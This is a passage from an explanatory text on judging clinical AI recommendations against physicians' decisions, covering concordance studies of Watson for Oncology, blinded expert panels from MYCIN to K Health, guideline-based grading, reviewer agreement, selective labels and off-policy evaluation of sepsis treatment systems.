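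The definition of agreement was generous too. A case counted as concordant if the board chose any treatment Watson listed as "recommended" or "for consideration", and Coiera could not find out how long the second list was. At the first comparison, the board chose a treatment Watson listed as "recommended" in 46% of cases. Other hospitals' results show a similar gap. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies and found 81.5% agreement with the "for consideration" treatments included and 52.7% without them, although not every study supplied both figures.

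Concordance also depended on where the physicians worked. For colorectal cancer, it was 91% among 250 patients at a Shanghai hospital, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, but 66.9% among the 175 patients in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*. Some of this variation has little to do with medical judgment. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* mentions Chinese research in which cost was the main reason for disagreement. If a physician chooses a cheaper drug because the patient can't afford the one Watson recommended, the disagreement isn't evidence that Watson's recommendation was medically wrong.

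In July 2018 the medical news site STAT published *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show*, which described slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented inside the company a year earlier. According to the article, IBM's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson proposed chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a prominent warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and should not be given to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this case came from testing and did not involve a real patient, and the slides did not mention harm to any patient.

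According to the slides, the fault lay in Watson's training. One or two physicians per type of cancer had trained it on invented cases, ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, so its advice reflected the preferences of a few specialists. Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the invented cases, saying that old records don't reflect the newest standards of care.

Norden had also helped write the Bengaluru study. When its first results came out, he said in Fierce Biotech's *Study* that the research was not designed to prove either side right or wrong, though he thought the agreement validated the system as useful. In his slides, he described IBM's concordance studies in general as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

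An AI system can have high concordance with physicians and still give dangerous advice. A recommendation that could kill the patient counts as one disagreement, the same as a harmless choice between two equivalent drugs. Ten potentially fatal recommendations among 638 cases would lower concordance by less than two percentage points.

Agreement has a deeper flaw as a reference standard because it counts the system as wrong whenever it differs from the physicians. In the thousand invented cases, physicians were right 780 times. A system that never made a mistake would agree with them in exactly those 780 cases, so its concordance would be 78%. The imperfect system in the example was right only 830 times, but its concordance was 80% because it shared 80 of the physicians' errors. A system that copied every physician decision would have 100% concordance despite being wrong 220 times.

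This probably happened to Watson to some extent. IBM said the 73% figure improved because the board reviewed its old cases "based on current science". If that is even partly right, Watson initially lost marks for following newer evidence than the board had at the time. Because the review was one-sided, we can't tell how often this happened.

Hospitals can still use concordance to decide which cases to review. In Bengaluru, concordance was lower for most groups of older patients than for those under 45. Coiera suggests that physicians may have thought aggressive treatment unwise for older people with other illnesses. Someone other than Watson or the board would have to judge whether the physicians were right about those patients.

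### A blinded panel in 1979

Researchers at Stanford had worked out a better method four decades earlier while evaluating MYCIN, a program they had built to choose antibiotics using rules drawn from specialists' experience. In their first evaluation, experts judged MYCIN's advice on blood infections, but the results were hard to interpret because the experts knew which advice was MYCIN's and disagreed about the best treatment.

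For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN received a written summary of each case up to the point of treatment, as did five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Each prescribed a treatment, and the hospital's actual treatment brought the total to ten prescriptions per case.

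Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. Yu and colleagues put the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not tell the judges that one prescriber was a computer program. Each judge first wrote down their own treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

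The judges found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65%. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, the hospital's actual treatment got 57.5%, and the student got 30%. MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings, which with ten cases could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that MYCIN was roughly as good as the specialists on these cases, at least when everyone worked from the same written facts.

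Specialists at a leading university wrote prescriptions that other specialists rejected more than a third of the time. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges. The other four wanted a second antibiotic as well and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable, and in such a case a panel can show only that specialists disagree.

Yu and colleagues also checked each prescription against the organism the patient turned out to have. MYCIN's drugs covered every treatable organism, and so did the hospital's treatment. But the hospital had given two or three antibiotics in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one or none would have been enough. The later laboratory result could show that a treatment would have worked, but the judges had to decide whether it was excessive.

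### The Cedars-Sinai and K Health panel

Zeltzer and colleagues published the best-known recent panel study in April 2025. It covered visits made in 2024 to the virtual urgent-care clinic that K Health runs with Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. Four physicians with at least ten years' experience reviewed all 199 visits (43.2% of 461) in which the AI's recommendations differed from the treating physician's. They also reviewed a random 85 of the visits in which the two agreed, and the researchers weighted these to represent all such visits.

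Two reviewers independently spent about 20 minutes on each visit, reading the patient's answers to the system's questions, the transcript of the video call and the physician's decisions. They scored the system and the physician separately on a four-point scale. If their scores for either differed by more than one level, they discussed the visit with a third reviewer, but each could keep their own score.

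| Score | System | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The system's advice scored higher in 20.8% of visits, the physician's decision scored higher in 11.3%, and the rest were ties. The physician therefore scored higher in about a third of the visits that weren't ties. Urinary complaints made up a fifth of all visits but accounted for about two thirds of the system's lead. The reviewers preferred the system in 40.8% of those visits and the physician in 9.2%. For vaginal symptoms, they preferred each in 14.4% of visits.

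The reviewers gave reasons in the 111 divergent visits where the scores differed and at least one answer was inadequate or worse. The system did better in 71 of these, most often because the physician had left out a test, such as a urine culture for someone with repeated urinary infections, or treated without one. Physicians also departed from guidelines, for example by prescribing antibiotics for a virus. They also failed to send patients to be seen in person and sometimes missed warning signs, such as eye pain in a contact lens wearer.

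Physicians did better in the other 40. They were less likely to send young, healthy people with COVID-19 to the emergency department. They also coped better when patients changed their story between the questionnaire and the call, and they could see signs on video that the system could not, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye. The system also made serious mistakes, including overlooking a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and was breathless lying down.

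The system's lead may be partly due to bias, because the reviewers knew which answers came from the system. Its advice came in a fixed format, while the physicians' was partly free text. The system led by about 96 visits to 52, so if this knowledge swung 22 visits from the physician to the system, the two would otherwise have been level. Nobody knows whether it affected the ratings, or which side a group of physicians would favor.

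K Health paid for the study, and its employees extracted and analysed records and helped to run the review. Academics from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation, which gives it some independence, but the company still helped to produce the scores.

The scale probably favoured the system, because an "optimal" answer had to follow guidelines and K Health had built guideline rules into the software. Reviewers could take the patient's circumstances into account, but a physician who treated a likely urinary infection without a culture would tend to be rated lower, even if the patient recovered just as quickly. Zeltzer and colleagues had no follow-up data that could show whether the missing tests affected patients' outcomes.

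The result also covers less than half of the clinic's 1,023 visits for acute symptoms in that period. The researchers included only the kinds of complaint on which earlier work had found the system accurate, and they left out the 133 visits in which it had withheld advice. The physicians still had to decide those cases, but the comparison doesn't count that work in their favor.

Because nobody knows which physicians read the advice, the panel could only compare two sets of decisions and could not judge physicians' decisions to override the advice. The study is decent evidence that, by other physicians' standards, the system's advice on simple complaints was at least as good as these physicians' decisions, but it is weaker evidence for the ten-point gap in optimal scores.

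### Guidelines as the answer key

A written standard settles some disagreements without an expert panel. For example, Watson recommended bevacizumab for a patient with severe bleeding, which the drug's warning rules out. Guidelines also take little effort to apply to thousands of cases, if someone can turn them into questions with definite answers.

Researchers at Google have now automated that step. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput et al., 2026) starts from 436 articles in BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that physicians consult during care. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, converted each article into lists of diagnoses, tests and complications, and into a decision tree for treatment. The tree for an irregular heartbeat, for example, has one branch for unstable patients, who need an electric shock to restore the rhythm,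 and another for stable patients, who get a different treatment. The model then wrote fictional patient cases to fit the branches, and automated checks compared each case with the source. The main test has 3,200 of these cases.

The system under test writes a plan for each patient, and a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, grades it against the article. Plans get the top grade if they match the recommendation or offer an appropriate alternative, such as an equivalent drug. The lower grades cover minor deviations that are safe, moderate deviations such as a significant omission, and major deviations such as an unsafe dose or a missed emergency. Adherence is the share of plans with the top grade.

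Without any help, adherence ranged from 71.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 83.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Adherence for Gemini 3.8 Flash rose to 84.6% when it could search the web and merge four drafts, and to 96.2% when it was given the relevant extract of the article. Major deviations stayed below 1% throughout. The models did best at listing possible diagnoses and worst at planning treatment.

Nine primary care physicians also wrote plans for 200 of the cases, one physician per case, using ordinary reference works but no AI. Their adherence was 50.5%. After they saw a plan by Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their own, adherence rose to 70.0%. Grades went up in 51 cases and down in 6.

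These results do not show that the models are much better physicians. More than half of the cases belonged in a hospital or a specialist's clinic, and on ordinary primary care cases the physicians' unaided adherence was 61%. Physicians also write short plans and leave some tests for the next visit, whereas a model can list as many tests as possible at no disadvantage. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that their grading penalises omissions more than needless tests, and that they did not test whether AI outperforms physicians. The improvement after seeing the AI's plan is also uncertain, because no comparison group revised its plans without AI. Models from the same family wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers, so they may share blind spots.

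The right answer by this standard depends on the edition. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the American articles from December 2025 and September 2026. The publisher had revised 283 of them, 140 of them in clinically important ways. The American and international editions also differ on diagnostic thresholds, first-choice drugs and doses, so a physician in London could follow the international edition correctly and be judged wrong under the American one. Anyone who uses guidelines to judge a divergence needs the ones that applied where and when it occurred.

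Sometimes the best decision departs from every edition of a guideline. Guidelines mostly deal with one disease at a time, and many patients have several. For an 85-year-old woman with arthritis, heart failure and weak kidneys, a common anti-inflammatory drug would ease her joints but could worsen the other two conditions, so a physician who withholds it is right even if the arthritis guideline recommends it. Bergamaschi and colleagues also mention patients' preferences and local shortages as sound reasons to depart from a guideline. A guideline may also be out of date.

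To separate good departures from careless ones, reviewers can ask whether the physician knew something decisive about the patient that the guideline does not allow for, as with Meehl's broken leg. The K Health reviewers did this when they considered a patient's travel plans in judging an antibiotic for a borderline sinus infection. An institution's eminence does not by itself justify departing from a guideline. One complaint in Norden's slides was that Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferences, which Watson had learned, departed from the national cancer guidelines, in some cases because of an "unconventional interpretation of evidence".

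### How far reviewers agree

People have to judge such departures, and they don't always agree. If two reviewers each decide whether the same 100 recommendations are acceptable, the usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance.

| | B: acceptable | B: not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A: acceptable | 70 | 10 |
| A: not acceptable | 10 | 10 |

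They agree on 80 of the 100, which sounds good. But each of them accepts 80% of the recommendations. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, both would have accepted 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both would have rejected 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on 68% without reading a word. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

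A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each reviewer had accepted only half of the recommendations and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. The same 80% agreement can therefore reflect different levels of agreement beyond chance.

Zeltzer and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.756 between pairs of reviewers. That is fairly high, but it measures agreement on the final scores, after discussion. The first two reviewers disagreed enough to need a third in 114 of the 199 divergent visits, so two reviewers working independently would probably have agreed much less.

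Agreement between automated graders and physicians also needs to be corrected for chance. Google's grader gave the same grade as a physician for 89% of 200 AI-written plans. If both gave the top grade to 80% of the plans, they would agree on at least 64% by chance, and kappa would be no more than about 0.7. Bergamaschi and colleagues had adjusted the grader's instructions using the same 200 cases, which tends to inflate agreement. A physician considered only one of the plans to contain a major deviation, so the test can't show whether the grader would detect dangerous advice.

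A high kappa also doesn't prove that the reviewers are right. If the MYCIN panel had consisted only of the four judges who favoured penicillin alone, they would have agreed perfectly that MYCIN's prescription was acceptable, while a panel of the other four would have unanimously found it unacceptable.

### What a credible panel needs

A panel therefore needs reviewers from several institutions, preferably with different training, and none should work for the developer or have treated the patients. In Bengaluru, the board reviewed disagreements with its own decisions. Each reviewer should write down an answer before seeing the others, as the MYCIN judges did, because a well-written recommendation can easily convince someone who has not yet thought about the case.

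Hiding the source takes more work now than it did in 1979. A prescription fits on one line, but a language model may write a page where a physician writes three words. Someone has to put both answers into the same format without adding or removing medical content. The researchers can then ask reviewers to guess which answer was the physician's. If the reviewers are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

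Reviewers also need all the information that the system or the physician had, including anything the physician saw or heard during the visit. It helps to ask them separately whether each answer was sensible given the information behind it, and whether it was right for the patient. If nobody has recorded a patient's pregnancy, for example, a system's recommendation can be sensible given the record but harmful to the patient.

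The sample should include some cases in which the system and the physician agreed, because only these can reveal mistakes they share. It should also include the cases in which the system withheld its advice. Reviewers should be able to call both answers acceptable or both wrong. The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish a real lead from a tie. If reviewers prefer the system in 60 of 100 divergent cases and the physician in 40, the system's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, which barely rules out a tie. Experts in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which is closer to the number needed to detect rare but serious errors.

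Researchers should publish kappa for the scores reviewers gave before any discussion, and report how many cases split the panel. They should also check the panel's verdicts against later facts where possible, as Yu and colleagues did with the organisms that caused each infection. Many divergent cases can't be checked this way, because there is no test result if the physician decided against the recommended test.

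## Testing recommendations that were not carried out

When a physician doesn't follow a system's recommendation, the patient's record shows how the physician's choice turned out, but not how the system's would have. Suppose a system recommends admitting a man with chest pain, but his physician sends him home, and a month later he is well. He might have been just as well if he had been admitted. If he had instead had a heart attack at home, he might have had it in hospital too.

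With many patients, researchers can compare those who received the recommended care with those who did not. But physicians decided who received it, usually for a reason, and that reason often affects how patients fare.

### Missing test results

Selective labels are outcomes that go missing because of the decisions under study, such as the results of tests that physicians decided against.

Suppose a system estimates that each of 1,000 emergency patients has a 20% risk of a blocked heart artery. Physicians test 300 of them and find 60 blockages, which matches the estimate. If the 700 untested patients have blockages at the same rate, the system's estimate is accurate overall and the physicians missed about 140 blockages. But the rate among untested patients may be different, depending on how the physicians chose whom to test.

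| How physicians chose | Blockages in 300 tested | Blockages in 700 untested | True risk, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 | 140 | 20% |
| By signs the system lacked | 60 | 14 | 7.4% |

In the first row, the system was right and physicians missed 140 blockages. In the second, physicians noticed something that was not in the system's data, such as how ill the patient looked, and missed only 14. Researchers who have results only for tested patients would see the same data in both cases.

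Leaving out untested patients can also inflate a system's sensitivity. Say 100 patients have blockages and the system flags 80 of them. If physicians test 60 of those 80, but only 5 of the 20 the system missed, then the system flagged 60 of the 65 known blockages. Its sensitivity appears to be 92% instead of 80%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

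The 2026 paper describes how the same gap can distort the training of software that predicts heart attacks from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. When a patient's ECG is unremarkable, a physician may still order a test for another reason, such as a blood result. The tested patients with unremarkable ECGs are therefore unusually likely to be ill, and software trained on them can learn to associate an unremarkable ECG with danger.

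A common correction is to give some tested patients extra weight so that they stand in for similar untested patients. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. For example, if physicians never test a certain kind of patient, no tested patients can stand in for that group. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' consistency to fill some of the gaps. This may help train a system, but it can't show whether physicians are right when they all disagree with the system.

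### Heart-attack tests that physicians skipped

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found a way to judge physicians' testing decisions without guessing the results of tests that were never done. Their study, published in a journal in 2022, covers 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They built a predictor from decision trees and a linear model, and trained it on 16,405 facts about each patient. The physicians never saw its predictions, so their decisions could diverge from the predictions but not override them.

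After 2.9% of visits, physicians ordered a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist looks inside the heart's arteries. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if the patient then had a stent or bypass surgery, and 14.6% of tested patients did.

The researchers could judge needless tests directly, because tested patients have results. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% of tests were positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. On average, testing cost about $90,000 per year of life gained, well below a common limit of $150,000. But 62% of the tests exceeded that limit, and in the lowest-risk fifth the cost was over $1.3 million. Physicians could therefore have skipped a large number of tests with little loss, even though testing was cost-effective on average.

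Missed tests were harder to judge. Physicians tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group, but as Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out, that shows only that physicians and the model disagreed. If the model's predictions were correct, testing the remaining high-risk patients would have found an implausible 2,738 blockages, about ten times as many as physicians had found in the same set of visits. Physicians had information that the original model lacked. When the researchers added ECG tracings for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, including all of the highest-risk untested ones.

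The researchers therefore looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and blockages or heart damage that physicians diagnosed late. Guidelines suggest considering a test if the chance of such an event is above 2%. These events occurred in 1.1% of untested patients overall but 8.3% of those in the two highest-risk groups. If physicians had skipped the tests because they could tell that those high-risk patients were safe, far fewer should have come to harm.

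Physicians seem not to have suspected a heart problem in many of the high-risk untested patients who had no ECG. If they had seen the danger but thought the patients too frail for a stent, they should still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and helps to guide other treatment. In this group, 4.3% had one of these events, more than twice the threshold.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared emergency department shifts to find out whether testing would have helped. Patients don't choose which staff are on duty when they arrive, and testing rates vary between shifts. For each patient, the researchers calculated the testing rate among the other patients on the same shift, and adjusted for the hour, day and time of year. Overall, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better. But among those with the highest predicted risk, arriving during the highest-testing shifts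 instead of the lowest reduced deaths over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

This comparison assumes that high-testing and low-testing shifts receive equally ill patients. Age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease were similar across shifts, and predicted risk differed only slightly. It also assumes that a shift affects long-term survival only through heart testing, which is harder to check. Staff who are quick to suspect a heart attack may also be quick to spot pneumonia, which could improve survival too. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that generally better care would also have helped low-risk patients, and they found no such benefit. That is only partly reassuring, because there are fewer deaths to prevent among low-risk patients.

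Comparing shifts also provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested. The researchers' estimates of the number of missing tests range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number physicians already performed, depending on which patients they assumed would benefit. They found a similar mixture of needless and missing tests in 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for older people, but they could not compare shifts in those records.

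The model greatly overestimated how many high-risk patients had blockages, but physicians also overlooked some who probably needed a test. The researchers learned this by using the model to find suspicious decisions, then judging those decisions by the patients' later health. If they had treated the model's predictions as correct, they would have blamed physicians for missing thousands of blockages that probably did not exist.

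### When a prediction changes the outcome

Even when researchers can see every patient's outcome, treatment may have changed it. Suppose a system flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into septic shock without prompt treatment. Physicians act on every warning and prevent shock in 30 of the 40. The records then show 10 cases of shock among the 100 flagged patients, so 90 of the warnings look like false alarms, even though 30 of those 90 correctly identified patients who would have gone into shock without treatment.

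When physicians act on a correct warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records, so the system will look less accurate the more effectively they respond. If the developer then retrains the system on these records, it may learn to rate such patients as low risk. Evaluating only the warnings that physicians ignored does not solve the problem, because physicians are more likely to ignore a warning about a patient who looks well.

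A prediction can also cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. Imagine that 100 older and 100 younger patients have surgery for the same cancer, and 50 of the older patients and 70 of the younger patients survive. A system learns to predict these survival rates. The hospital then stops operating on anyone whose predicted survival is below 60%, and without surgery only 30 of the next 100 older patients survive.

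The new rule has caused 20 deaths, yet the system now ranks patients better. Its discrimination has risen from 60% to 70%, counting ties as half, because the older patients now do even worse than the younger ones. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the system had improved.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) works out mathematically when a model can harm patients like this and still discriminate well. In the example, a calibration check would have revealed a problem, because the system predicted 50% survival for older patients and only 30% survived. But good calibration would not have been reassuring either, because the paper also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not changed what happens to patients, and so was useless for making decisions.

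The problem is especially serious after cardiac arrest. When physicians expect that a comatose patient will never recover, they may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the forecast. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) tries to supply the missing outcomes by asking experts how patients would have fared if treatment had continued. The researchers don't claim to produce one corrected answer for every patient. The experts can disagree, as on any panel, and nobody can check their answers against actual outcomes of continued treatment.

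### Scoring a treatment rule on old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have fared if physicians had followed a system's advice throughout. It uses the records of patients whom physicians treated using their own judgment, and relies on those who happened to receive what the system would have recommended. It gives these patients extra weight so that they also represent similar patients who received different treatment.

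Suppose a system recommends a drug for all 1,000 patients in a set of records. Physicians gave the drug to 100 of the 500 mildly ill patients, and 95 of those survived. They gave it to 400 of the 500 severely ill patients, and 240 of those survived. In total, 335 of the 500 treated patients (67%) survived, but most of those treated were severely ill.

The correction is to weight each patient who got the drug by the inverse of their chance of getting it. Mildly ill patients had a 1 in 5 chance, so each one who got it counts five times. Severely ill patients had a 4 in 5 chance, so each one who got it counts 1.25 times. The estimate for giving everyone the drug is then (95 × 5 + 240 × 1.25) ÷ 1,000, or 77.5%.

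When a patient's treatment involves several decisions, the weights for each decision multiply. The general formula, which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give in slightly different notation, is

*V* = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *wᵢ* × *Rᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = ∏ [*q*(*aᵢₜ* | *sᵢₜ*) ÷ *p*(*aᵢₜ* | *sᵢₜ*)].

- *V* is the estimated average result if the system had chosen every treatment.
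- *N* is the number of patients in the records.
- *Rᵢ* is the result for patient *i*, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death.
- *wᵢ* is that patient's weight.
- *sᵢₜ* is the patient's recorded condition at time *t*, and *aᵢₜ* is the treatment the patient then received.
- *q* is the probability that the system would choose that treatment for a patient in that condition.
- *p* is the probability that physicians would choose it.
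- Σ means adding up over all patients, and ∏ means multiplying over all of one patient's decisions.

If a system always recommends a single treatment, *q* is 1 for that treatment and 0 for every other. A patient whose physician departed from the advice even once therefore has a weight of zero and drops out of the estimate.

The formula gives the right answer on average only if the records contain everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If the records in the example had not shown how ill patients were, everyone who got the drug would have had the same weight of 2. The estimate would have been 67%, making the drug look more than ten points worse than it is.

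Even with perfect records, very few patients will have received the treatment the system would have chosen throughout a long series of decisions. Three days in intensive care, divided into four-hour steps, involve 18 decisions. If physicians match the system's choice half the time, independently at each step, the chance that they match all 18 is (1/2)¹⁸, or about 1 in 262,000. A database of 100,000 patients would probably contain no match. If it did contain one, that patient would count as about 262,000 people. Even if physicians matched the system 90% of the time, only about 15% of patients would match throughout.

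Gottesman and colleagues had this problem when they trained a system to choose doses for real sepsis patients and tried to evaluate it on the records of 3,855 others. On average, only 25 of these patients had received the recommended treatment at every step, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. A rule that always picked the treatment physicians most often chose for patients in the same condition matched only 167. Physicians vary so much that few patients receive the most common treatment at every step.

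### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it with reinforcement learning, in which software learns which series of choices leads to the best final result. It learned from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, sorting patients' conditions into 750 types. Every four hours, it chose one of 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

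The researchers then evaluated the AI Clinician on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, its choices had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the physicians' choices. The main difference was that it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than physicians gave. Patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time, instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

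To avoid discarding nearly every patient, the researchers evaluated the AI Clinician as if it chose a treatment other than the one it recommended 1% of the time. This keeps patients in the calculation after a disagreement, but those whose physicians disagreed with it several times still receive almost no weight.

The following year, a critique by Jeter and colleagues (2019), *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that a rule of never giving any drugs usually scored better than the physicians. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same anomaly with one of their own estimators. Only patients who got no fluid or vasopressor match such a rule, and physicians mostly leave the least ill patients untreated. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that the anomaly had appeared elsewhere in sepsis research, and warns that it can arise when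 an evaluation doesn't adjust for how ill patients were to begin with.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, accepted this explanation but denied that it accounted for their own result. They argued that if the method had favoured healthy, untreated patients, the AI Clinician would mostly have recommended no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressor than physicians gave. They also pointed out that Jeter's team had not reproduced their system, because it had used a different model and only 5,366 patients. These are fair replies, but they don't establish that the patients who counted most in the estimate were as ill as the rest.

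The low mortality among patients with matching doses is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern with their own system, then drew the same graph for a rule that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For both rules, mortality was again lowest where the physician's dose was closest to the rule's. Most recommended doses were small, so a large gap usually meant the physician had given a large dose, and physicians give large doses to patients who are already likely to die.

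Another of their experiments raises doubts about whether the system's advice is consistent. They trained a simplified version that sorted patients into 100 groups, then repeated the training with different random starting points. The new versions chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time, so whether a physician's dose counted as a divergence would have depended largely on chance.

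The comparison may also underrate physicians. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) explains that researchers may model physicians as choosing at random among the treatments that patients in the same recorded condition received. Suppose two patients have identical records, but the physician can see that one is swollen with fluid. A good physician will give fluid only to the other, and will get better results than the model predicts.

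In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues conceded that when the AI and the physicians choose differently, "little inference can be drawn", whichever of them was right. This seriously limits the method's use for judging divergences, because it learns mainly from cases in which the two agreed. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 conditions, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237, 5% or fewer had. They described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Another group of sepsis researchers did not use off-policy evaluation in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) because they considered it too unreliable in this setting.

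### When to start vasopressin

Newer research addresses the narrower question of when to add a second drug in septic shock. Physicians usually treat the condition with norepinephrine and may add vasopressin if the patient's blood pressure stays low. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to find the best time to do so in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, a *JAMA* study known as OVISS that covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. They trained the model on 3,608 of these patients, all from five California hospitals, according to a summary by the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), also titled *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025).

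In a summary for clinicians, Lesnick reports that the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas physicians gave it to 31%. At least 56 of every 100 patients therefore did not receive vasopressin even though the model recommended it. The model also recommended starting it earlier than physicians did, at a median of four hours into shock instead of five, and at a lower norepinephrine dose, 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower for patients whose physicians followed the model's recommendation (plausible range 9% to 27%).

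That is a large effect for a drug with a modest record. *ABC's of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, advises caution because in randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs the risk of death was only about 5% lower, with a range that includes no benefit. Both findings could be true, because the trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, while OVISS examined when to give it. The guide mentions earlier analyses in which timing and patient selection seemed to matter.

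Another explanation is that the patients who got vasopressin early were less ill. Someone who deteriorates within an hour may need a high dose of norepinephrine before anyone can add vasopressin. That patient counts as a late start and is also more likely to die. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, reports higher mortality among patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses, and attributes it to how ill they were, not to the exact timing. Kalimouttou and colleagues could adjust for differences in the records, but not for what physicians saw at the bedside and didn't write down.

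In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions about starting vasopressin than clinicians do. It does give a good reason to test earlier vasopressin, as the VASSPR trial does by assigning hospitals to start the drug when a patient's norepinephrine dose is low or when it is high.

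### Staying close to what physicians already do

Old records are most useful for judging a recommendation when physicians disagree about similar patients. If some start vasopressin early and others late for reasons unrelated to the patient, the records show how patients fared under each choice. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's comparison of shifts relied on the same kind of variation. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to evaluate only treatments that physicians have often given, and rules that don't differ much from current practice. They doubt that the data will reveal an excellent treatment plan that no clinician has ever tried.

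This advice limits what such studies can find. A system that differs from physicians only slightly is easier to evaluate but has less room to improve on them. If it recommends something that physicians almost never do, evaluators can't tell from the records whether the recommendation is an improvement or a dangerous mistake.

Researchers have still not solved the problem of testing recommendations that were not carried out. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, finds that most work in the field still develops treatment rules from old records, often from one or two intensive-care databases. Zhao asks researchers to report how many patients effectively contribute to each estimate, to use several estimation methods, and to compare a system with simple clinical rules as well as with physicians. Agreement among the methods is a useful check but not proof,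 since they may all rely on the same false assumption about what the records contain.

Zhao also points out that a score for the system alone does not describe what would happen in a hospital, where physicians accept some recommendations, change or delay others, and ignore the rest. A high estimated value for the AI Clinician, for instance, is calculated as if physicians gave every dose it chose. If they followed it only when its dose matched their own, their patients' outcomes would not change.

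## Calibration and the decision to act

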